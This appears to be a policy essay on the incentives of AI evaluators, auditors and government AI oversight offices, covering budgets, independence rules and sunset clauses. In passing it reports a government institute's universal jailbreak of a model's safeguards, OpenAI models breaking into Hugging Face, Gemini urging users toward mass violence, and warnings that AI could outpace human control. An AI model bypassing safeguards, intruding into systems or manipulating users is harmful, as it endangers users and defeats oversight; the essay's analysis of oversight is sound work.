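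Evaluators have raised their standard as AI models have become more capable, unlike Levari's students, who lowered theirs. A model now has to do more than its predecessors did to get the same score. An evaluator that wanted to go on announcing dangerous models would do better to keep the old tests, because every new model would pass them.

AI's growing ability is also visible outside the tests. METR removed the discovery of new cybersecurity flaws from a list of things AI would probably be able to do one day, because AI can now do it. METR's report to donors describes agents that recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take a person weeks.

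Harder tests create work for the people who write them. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios about a request to build a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Esposito and Zhang use data from micro1, a company that supplies expert evaluators and so benefits if people think such experts are scarce and valuable. In their model, private firms still spend too little on good tests, because the public gets most of the benefit and the firms can charge for only part of it.

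Researchers could get better evidence of a shifting definition by holding the models' behaviour constant. They could mix records of AI incidents from 2024 and 2026, remove the dates and ask evaluators to grade how serious each one was. If evaluators graded the older incidents as more serious now than they did at the time, their standard has changed. It could have changed for good reasons, such as a better understanding of what an incident might lead to, so researchers would also need to check whether the evaluators with the most to gain had changed their grading the most.

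For now, AI evaluators don't need to invent or preserve a problem to stay in work, because developers keep releasing more capable models. Evaluators have not yet had to show whether they would admit that a danger had passed.

### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City has more experience with commercial AI audits, though much simpler ones. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated tools to screen job applicants to have those tools independently audited for bias at least once a year and to publish a summary. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

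The law bars auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the client chooses and pays the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform. The auditor has little reason to exaggerate bias, because the law requires an audit no matter how fair the tool is.

Under-reporting is the larger problem, though much of it happens before an auditor writes anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from 13. An employer can decide that its tool doesn't influence hiring enough for the law to apply, and outsiders usually can't tell whether that is true. Some employers may not use such tools at all, so the missing reports don't prove that hundreds of them broke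 the law.

An employer also has a reason not to publish an unfavourable audit, since a published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue. If employers with poor results publish less often than others, the published audits will make employers as a group look better than they are, even if every auditor calculated the ratios correctly. Evaluators of advanced AI have the same problem when a company can withdraw from an assessment without anyone knowing.

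Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of the New York system for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law left important terms unclear, including who counts as an independent auditor, and that auditors, vendors and employers filled the gaps in ways that failed to protect applicants. A stricter definition of independence would help with this, but not with employers who never hire an auditor.

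The city did little to find those employers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had waited mainly for complaints, but applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and it received two in two years.

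## Government AI oversight offices

The New York department had a law to enforce but seldom looked for employers who were breaking it. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, examine AI far more thoroughly, but they can test unreleased models only with the developers' permission. The EU AI Office has been able to compel developers to cooperate only since August 2026. All three offices are publicly funded, so officials who wanted a larger budget would have a reason to keep politicians worried, as in Niskanen's model.

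### Mandates, money and measures of success

Britain founded its institute in 2023 to study the most serious risks from advanced AI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it is part of a ministry rather than a regulator with its own statute. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that its role is to gather evidence about risks and inform government decisions. When a peer asked whether the institute would get binding powers, Lloyd (2025) answered for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

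The Treasury and Parliament control the institute's funding. In its research plans to 2030, DSIT (2025) gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, to "maintain current operations". In October 2026 the government added £120 million, equal to half the £240 million planned for those four years, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

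In its annual report, DSIT (2026) cited as evidence of the institute's success more than 30 models tested, a first report on AI trends, access agreements with the major developers and over 100 technical staff. These figures measure the institute's activity. The department listed the institute's work under the goal of trustworthy technology, and that goal's only key indicator was the share of adults who had recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share could fall to zero while advanced AI remained dangerous, or stay high long after the institute had finished its work.

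CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for full funding of NIST's AI work. CAISI's share is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

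Influential figures have supported giving CAISI more money. Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). A draft bill in June proposed $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). Later that month, a House committee advanced a measure to establish CAISI in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). Without such a law, the administration can rename or reorganize CAISI as it likes. In 2026, CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations of particular models, which had been outsiders' best means of judging its work. Congress began asking why in August.

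The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and draws on the Commission's budget, which the European Parliament and the member states approve. Its powers come from the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and require changes. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

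The office was short of people to use these powers, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, gave $500,000 to the nonprofit FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests that the office needed to measure whether models manipulate people. Donors worried about AI were paying for some of the regulator's tests, which could lead the office to favour the risks these groups specialise in. But FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, and Google then cut such responses by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI seems to have reduced the problem it audits in that case, although the figure comes from a charity that funds it.

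These arrangements don't set a level of risk at which an office should shrink or close, and none of the offices has a sunset clause, which would close it unless legislators renewed it. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate its AI Office by August 2028, including whether the office needs more powers and resources. The Commission could conclude that the office needs fewer, but it would be evaluating part of itself.

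### New names in London and Washington

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a committee of MPs, Kyle (2025) said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in the department covered. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

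Kyle pointed to a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. The institute's budget did not grow with that risk. The plans published that October cut it by 9% and then froze it until 2030, before adjusting for inflation. Kyle also did not argue that bias had become less of a problem. Politics better explains the decision to drop it. Three days before the announcement, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

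The American office went through a similar change in June 2025, when Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had begun under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The second task gives the office a reason to play down problems that foreign regulators might act on. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

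The two offices test models from many of the same companies, so differences in the models cannot explain why the offices fared differently in 2026. CAISI's new director in April lasted only days, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The administration then planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the office more money.

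In Britain, Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), and the extra £120 million followed in October. The institute already had unusually good access to power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Such an adviser can get a warning heard quickly. But Leung also helped to set up zones meant to attract AI investment, and exaggerating the dangers would have made that work harder.

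Rising risk may still explain the timing of the British increase. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that July, and Burnham called it "unbelievable" how fast AI had grown as a public issue since then. Earlier in 2026 the models were improving too, yet Founders Pledge judged that political support for the institute was weakening and gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, $100,000 for polling and publicity to defend Britain's AI safety bodies. The institute's prospects seem to have depended on how worried ministers and the public were, and that worry can grow long after the danger does, or before it.

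These changes also make it harder to count which agencies survive. Since early 2025 the British institute has changed its name, its place in government and some of its functions. Lewis counted an American agency as terminated when all three had changed, so under a strict reading of that rule the institute might count as terminated in the year its funding rose most.

### Testing with the developer's permission

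The British institute has depended on developers' goodwill from the start. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at a summit the previous November. Access later improved. ITPro's *Reports* recounts that in August 2026 Narayan, now the AI minister, called Britain's early access to advanced models "really, really unique", since only the United States had the same.

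A dispute in April 2026 showed the limits of this access. The institute tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.5, and found it the most capable in the world at individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI was releasing a version to the public and relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method that would let users bypass those safeguards.

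OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not run proper tests on that version, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for the repair. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepted that the safeguards might well be sound, but argued that developers should no longer make the final decision on releasing such a model.

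Both the jailbreak and the missing check became public, so the institute's dependence on OpenAI did not keep the bad news secret. The institute's lack of power did more damage here than any reluctance to offend OpenAI. It could not delay the release until it had retested the model, whereas engineers in Gujarat could return to a factory unannounced and measure the smoke again. The case provides less evidence of how the institute would behave if OpenAI threatened to withdraw access altogether.

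After the Hugging Face incident, Narayan said the government would consider making tests compulsory if necessary. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Clifford's case concerned a different agency, but the institute's staff could face the same temptation as the patent examiners who favoured their future employers.

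Burnham was still asking companies to cooperate at the end of November, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Compulsory testing would make the institute much less dependent on developers. It would probably also bring the institute more staff and money, so the institute stands to gain if its warnings persuade Parliament to require it.

### Who gains from alarm

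Critics of AI regulation often say that alarm benefits the people who spread it. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was harming start-ups. His accusation resembles Stigler's theory that established companies seek regulation because it keeps out competitors.

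Safety laws could plausibly protect large AI companies from smaller competitors. If a law cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. A licence that only large companies could afford would protect them even more. Private verification organisations could also profit, because developers would buy more checks if the law required them.

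Sam Altman made a related accusation in April 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities. He called "fear-based marketing" an effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few, and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling the shelter. But Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and in 2023 he himself urged the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models.

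Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the charge about start-ups within days. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, spared companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Under a law with that threshold, the start-up in the example would pay nothing. This is a good answer to the claim about small companies, but it doesn't rule out other benefits to Anthropic, such as a reputation for caution that attracts customers, or rules that require large rivals to adopt precautions it already takes.

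A warning can also be true even if whoever gives it profits from it. Pointing out that Anthropic might benefit doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, which would require Sacks to show that the laws departed from the public interest and that Anthropic's lobbying was the reason.

Sacks's claim about Anthropic, even if true, would not show that government offices exaggerate. Officials at the British institute get no share of Anthropic's sales and gain nothing when a start-up fails. They may have an interest in a larger budget, but the evidence for that would have to come from their own reports. The two claims are connected only if officials adopt a company's warnings without checking them, or if the company and the office benefit from the same law.

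OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, although CAISI tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI may want competent testing. A stronger federal office could also help companies argue that separate state laws are unnecessary, and Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind the bill to put CAISI into law, was preparing legislation to override those state laws. If companies support CAISI for that reason, the risk that it will under-report problems is more concerning than the risk that it will exaggerate them.

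The British institute gave its strongest public warning in a letter to Burnham in November 2026. It wrote that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, though it was "highly uncertain" about this, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Treasury had announced the extra £120 million five weeks before the letter appeared, so publishing it cannot have won that money, though it may help with the next request. Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, and the publicity also served his aim of an international agreement on AI. The institute had earlier criticized research on scheming models for relying on anecdotes, which also counts against the idea that it welcomes any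 alarming result.

CAISI's conduct fits the theory of a budget-seeking bureau even less well. In the second half of 2026, CAISI was publishing nothing, even though the public was anxious about AI and some members of Congress wanted to spend more on it. An office free to pursue its own growth would have been unlikely to stop publishing then.

### What can be checked so far

Exaggerated claims about what a model can do are the easiest to check. Once a model is publicly available, other testers can give it the same tasks under the same conditions and compare the scores. If government offices regularly reported more dangerous abilities than testers with no budget at stake, that would be evidence of over-reporting. This comparison works for hacking exercises with a clear result, but much less well for the institute's judgement that AI might escape human control.

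Under-reporting at CAISI could also come to light if Congress obtained the unpublished evaluations and compared them with what the developers had told the public about the same models.

Warnings about rising capabilities preceded a frozen budget in London in 2025 and a large increase in 2026, while CAISI's allocation stayed small. The increase could be evidence for problem dependence, and the freeze evidence against it. There are too few budgets to settle the question, and doing so will take many more from more countries.

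Researchers cannot yet test for non-completion at these offices. The British institute and CAISI cannot repair a model themselves, so OpenAI had to fix the flaw the institute found in GPT-5.5's safeguards. The EU AI Office can order repairs, so within a few years researchers may be able to see whether it keeps cases open after developers have complied. Because a case may also stay open if it is difficult, they would need to compare the office's decisions with those of outside experts.

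Like the private evaluators, these offices have existed only while AI capabilities were rising, so none has yet had to announce that a danger has passed. The British institute may face a smaller version of that test sooner. If safeguards against one kind of misuse held up for several years, it would have to decide whether to move the team that tests them to other work. Its withdrawal from research on bias does not show how it would decide, because a minister ordered the withdrawal and the problem had not gone away.

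## Rules meant to protect auditors' independence

In 2026 the Illinois legislature, members of Congress, the White House and the evaluators themselves all drew up rules about who may audit AI companies. Nearly all of these rules guard against auditors who are too close to the AI industry, and very few deal with auditors who would lose work if AI became safer. That priority is understandable because the evidence for client dependence, above all the Gujarat experiment, is much stronger. But a rule that makes an auditor independent of its client can still leave it just as dependent on AI being unsafe.

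### The evaluators' own standard

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September after the heads of several AI companies had backed the idea. Under its terms, an AI company may not own, govern or have other significant business with an evaluator it embeds. The evaluator keeps editorial control and may not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. Evaluators also need protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after unflattering conclusions.

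This last condition protects an evaluator that embarrasses a company, but no condition protects one that loses its grants because it found less danger than its donors expected. Although the ban on contingent rewards is broad enough to cover donors, a foundation can stop funding an evaluator without having promised to pay it for alarming results.

The letter also calls on companies to embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This could limit exaggeration as well as leniency, though it would work better if the evaluators shared fewer funders. Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain work if every leading company followed the letter. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are academics with much less to gain.

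The forum has a longer standard, AEF-1, which METR and Transluce have begun to use. People involved in the forum pointed Bak-Coleman to it after the first article on evaluators' links to the AI industry. In response, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists five gaps.

One is that AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or hope to join. Scientific journals usually look further back, and the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found three cases that the checklist's question missed:

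- Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI.
- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while taking part in METR's autumn assessment of the company, and METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

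AEF-1 also bars a company from controlling the evaluator that assesses it, but does not expressly bar the company's competitors from controlling that evaluator. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may discuss the recommendations those ties affect but may not vote on them.

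The remaining gaps concern family and friends, the hope of future access, and donors who hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, so the forum could reply that these are mostly faults in the checklist. METR disclosed the job talks, which is how Bak-Coleman knew of them, and its "No" correctly answered a question that was too narrow. But anyone who read only the checklist would have missed the conflict, and disclosure doesn't stop an evaluator from wanting the job.

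An evaluator controlled by a company's rival might well exaggerate the company's faults, but it would do so to please the rival. None of the five gaps concerns evaluators whose grants or careers would suffer if AI proved easy to control. The forum and its critic both overlook this conflict of interest.

### Who hires the auditor under the new laws

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois audit requirement in July 2026. It goes further than the laws of California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other and that payment may not depend on the audit's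 results.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an almost identical audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures are good enough, which is a harder question than whether they follow their own rules. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending in a House committee. It would override the Illinois law, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

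The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to report where their money comes from and prove their independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers had remained independent. The Act does not require independence from anything else, so a verifier that relied entirely on donors who fear AI could still meet this requirement.

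The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much vaguer. President Trump and the heads of companies including Google, Anthropic and Meta promised that each developer would "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An independent committee of each company's board would receive the auditor's reports, which gives auditors a way to bypass executives who dislike them. The accord is voluntary, though the administration was considering whether to make it law, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

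Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord never defines who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The objection is correct, but Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications might bring it business and keep out competitors, as Stigler's theory would predict.

| Rule | Who hires the auditor | Pay that depends on findings | Other ties to the developer |
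|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' letter | The company | Banned | No ownership or other significant business |
| Illinois law | The developer | Banned | No financial interest either way |
| White House accord | The company | Not defined | Not defined |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditors | The developer | Banned | No financial interest either way |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | The developer | Left to regulators | Left to regulators |

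In every row, the company being audited picks its auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the reform. California's SB 813 would have let AI developers do the same, and would have offered them protection from lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. The bill failed in 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. California did create a status for verification organisations, but developers are free to ignore them. In Connecticut's pilot, a certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it, so companies will have a reason to look for a verifier who grants one easily.

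Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, argues that competition will improve verifiers' methods and that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves unreliable. Competition helps if developers look for the most accurate verifier, but when credit rating agencies competed, banks chose the ones that gave the most generous ratings.

Brundage and colleagues saw this danger in January 2026 and proposed standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also urged research into ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They proposed a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, similar to the body that inspects the accountants of American public companies. This nonprofit would also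 depend on a problem, because it would need bad auditors to justify its budget, but it could catch an auditor that exaggerated.

### What a ban on contingent pay leaves open

Of the common rules, only a ban on pay that depends on findings works against both kinds of dependence. It stops a developer from paying extra for a clean report, and it rules out a bounty for each fault found, like the fees Medicare's recovery auditors earn.

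A ban on fees that depend on an audit's result does not stop a developer from changing auditors. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and has a 90% chance of keeping the contract after a mild report, but a 50% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report costs the auditor $400,000 in expected fees for the next year alone, even though the fee for each audit doesn't depend on its result.

Illinois's yearly audit requirement reduces problem dependence more than the ban does, although the legislators may not have intended this. A developer must pay for an audit whether the last one found ten faults or none. An auditor would lose this work only if every report was clean and legislators repealed the law as a result, and a single firm has little influence over that.

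Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have more opportunity to create work for themselves. Each verifier would decide how often to report, based partly on how severe the risks are, with a minimum of one report every six months. If the developer paid by the report, a verifier that found the risks severe could justify monthly reports and earn six times as much. It would be less free to pad its bills than the Austrian repair shops were, because the developer could refuse to hire it again. Regulators could also prevent the problem by requiring a flat annual fee.

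The bill's penalties also favour caution. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. The bill has no matching penalty for false alarms, so a verifier would be safest listing every conceivable weakness. Bova et al.'s vigilant scheme has the same flaw. But the developer's power to switch verifiers would put pressure on them to report fewer weaknesses, and it is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger.

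### Fee caps and fixed terms

Courts and prosecutors have more experience than AI regulators with auditors who might prolong their work. The Justice Department's 2021 rules call for annual fee caps and fixed terms for monitors. A judge can renew a term after evaluating the monitor's performance.

An annual cap limits the cost of a monitorship but does little to shorten it. If a court caps the fee at $1 million a year, the monitor can still earn another $1 million by staying a sixth year. If the court instead caps the fee at $5 million for the whole job, a monitor who has used up the money earns nothing for a sixth year. The monitor might then certify the police department too early, or the department might wait for the money to run out.

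Fixed terms work better if nobody can renew them. In the earlier example of an auditor paid 100 a year, a single five-year term reduced the value of prolonging the problem by about two thirds. A renewable term restores much of that value, but it also lets a judge keep a good monitor and dismiss a slow one. To do that, the judge has to be able to tell the two apart, which was difficult in Oakland.

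In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division issued new rules for the monitors it places in companies that settle criminal cases. The rules cap hourly rates and require monitors to submit a budget for approval. Prosecutors, the company and the monitor must also meet at least twice a year, which gives the company a chance to object to unnecessary work. The division had also reviewed its existing monitorships and ended some early.

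These rules reduce the risk that a monitor will invent work, but they could also increase client dependence. Companies have an incentive to call a monitor's work unnecessary, and a monitor who has to defend each extra investigation in front of the company may not propose one that is needed. Nobody seems to have compared how long monitorships lasted, or how often companies broke the law again, under the old and new rules.

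### Sunset clauses and closing too early

Lewis's finding that temporary agencies were much more likely to close suggests that sunset clauses have some effect, but the states' experience is less encouraging. In *Sunset*, a survey of state laws, Richard Kearney (1990) found that 36 American states adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1981, but about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and the agencies they closed were mostly minor.

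The law on independent counsels is a closer test, because these prosecutors had an unusually strong stake in the problem they investigated. Congress created the position in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to investigate senior officials whom the president's own prosecutors might protect. A counsel had no fixed budget or deadline, and the office closed when the investigation ended. The law expired every five years unless renewed. Congress let it lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it lapse again in 1999, after the best-known counsel, Kenneth Starr, advised senators not to renew it.

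The expiry prevented new appointments, but counsels already at work could continue. A court had appointed David Barrett in 1995 to investigate whether Henry Cisneros, the housing secretary, had lied to the FBI about payments to a former mistress. Cisneros pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 1999 and paid a $10,000 fine. Barrett's office stayed open until 2006 and spent more than $20 million. Barrett said officials had obstructed a related tax investigation. That may be true, but the sunset clause gave nobody the power to end his investigation sooner. An end date has to apply to investigations under way as well as to the law that permits them.

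Sunset dates also let politicians threaten an agency for unrelated reasons. In 2017 Texas legislators ended their regular session without renewing the board that licenses and disciplines the state's doctors. A dispute over property taxes and which toilets transgender people could use had held up the renewal, and the governor had to call a special session to save the board. An AI office facing such a deadline might avoid offending whichever politicians controlled the vote. If it also tried to frighten them into renewing it, its problem dependence would get worse.

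Congress chose a better trigger for closing the office of the inspector general who audited American spending on rebuilding Iraq. The office had to close 180 days after the unspent reconstruction money fell below $250 million, and it closed in 2013. The inspector general could not postpone this by finding more fraud, because the date depended on an account balance. It's hard to think of an equivalent for AI, since computing power and the number of new models are easy to count but don't measure danger.

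Closing an inspectorate too early can cost far more than keeping it. Suppose it costs $10 million a year to run, and without it the old problem has a 5% chance each year of returning and doing $500 million of damage. Closing it saves $10 million a year but adds $25 million a year in expected losses. Legislators will see the saving immediately but may not see any damage for twenty years.

New York City cut back its tuberculosis programme as the disease declined, and cases then nearly tripled between 1978 and 1992. Thomas Frieden and colleagues (1995) described the epidemic in *Tuberculosis in New York City*. HIV and crowded homeless shelters also contributed to the spread. The programme treated patients and did not audit anyone, but legislators considering cuts to an inspectorate must also judge whether the problem has gone or is only under control. Sometimes the improvement lasts, as it did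 after Medicare cut back its hospital audits. Before closing, an office could test this by reducing its inspections in a few randomly chosen places.

### Rotation and the ban on selling repairs

Rotation limits the future fees an auditor can protect by being lenient. It also brings in a successor who will look at the same records, which may make auditors stricter near the end of a term. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) found signs of this in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, a study of company accounts in China. Auditors required more corrections in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the successor's first year.

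Those auditors' clients wanted clean accounts, so the study is evidence about client dependence. Rotation could also reveal that a monitor had failed to finish its work, if a new one did in six months what the last had left undone for years. But rotation helps little when the auditee picks the replacement, as Gujarat's three-year limit showed, or when every possible successor belongs to a specialism that depends on the same problem for its income. Losing expertise through rotation would be especially harmful in AI, where few organisations could take over from METR.

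A ban on selling repairs removes a reason to exaggerate faults. It also removes a reason to overlook them, because an auditor with a large consulting contract may go easy on the client to keep it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts, and in 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the public companies they audit. Under the AI Evaluator Forum letter, Apollo Research could not assess OpenAI while selling it large amounts of Apollo's Watcher software.

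The separation has a drawback, because the people who found a fault often know best how to fix it. If the ban covers free advice, it could even encourage non-completion, because it would give auditors a respectable excuse for not providing the kind of guidance that Oakland's police chiefs complained they lacked. A sensible rule would forbid auditors to sell repairs but require them to state in writing what would satisfy them.

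Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would recommend corrective actions and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The verifier would then have seven days to give a written opinion on whether the response was adequate. But the verifier would be judging the response to its own recommendations, and it could add new ones in the next report. The government could order another assessment to check whether the corrections had worked, which would at least let someone else decide when they were complete.

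### Fixed definitions and second measurements

A fixed definition stops an auditor from keeping its count of problems up by including milder ones. It could also limit the unintentional drift that Levari and colleagues found. The FRONTIER Act, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Officials could not lower those figures to create more work for themselves.

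The bill also limits the new office's expansion by letting officials raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a company under the law. This is one of the few clauses that directly counter problem dependence, whether or not that was its purpose. The office could still grow if more companies crossed the thresholds, and the clause could leave a small company that learned to build a dangerous model cheaply outside the law.

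Legislators can also change the official size of a problem by redefining it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the federal bill, any such theft counts, and so does any loss of control over a model. If Congress passed the bill, official counts of critical incidents could rise sharply even if AI companies had become more careful. Officials could avoid misleading the public by publishing figures under both definitions for a few years.

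Much of what AI auditors do is hard to define so precisely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise, and that even well-designed tests often don't measure what assessors want them to. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model meets the federal bill's central standard, which is that its expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A definition fixed in 2026 might also leave out dangers that emerge by 2028, and an auditor held strictly to it would then under-report them.

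Second measurements, like the random rechecks in Gujarat, can catch errors in both directions. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier one, but it doesn't require random checks or reward accuracy. Officials with a stake in the problem might mainly recheck reassuring reports. Choosing reports at random would prevent this, but it would use scarce expert time on models nobody was worried about.

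The bill's strongest protection against non-completion applies to its emergency powers. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would have to state what would end the suspension. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. But if officials needed more than 90 days to understand a dangerous model, they might have to let it back into use or make a new finding on weak evidence.

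### Insurers who pay when harm occurs

AI Frontiers proposes replacing hired verifiers with a requirement that developers buy liability insurance for harm their models might do. Insurers would examine the models to set premiums. An insurer that judged a dangerous model to be safe would charge too little and lose money when harm occurred. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed.

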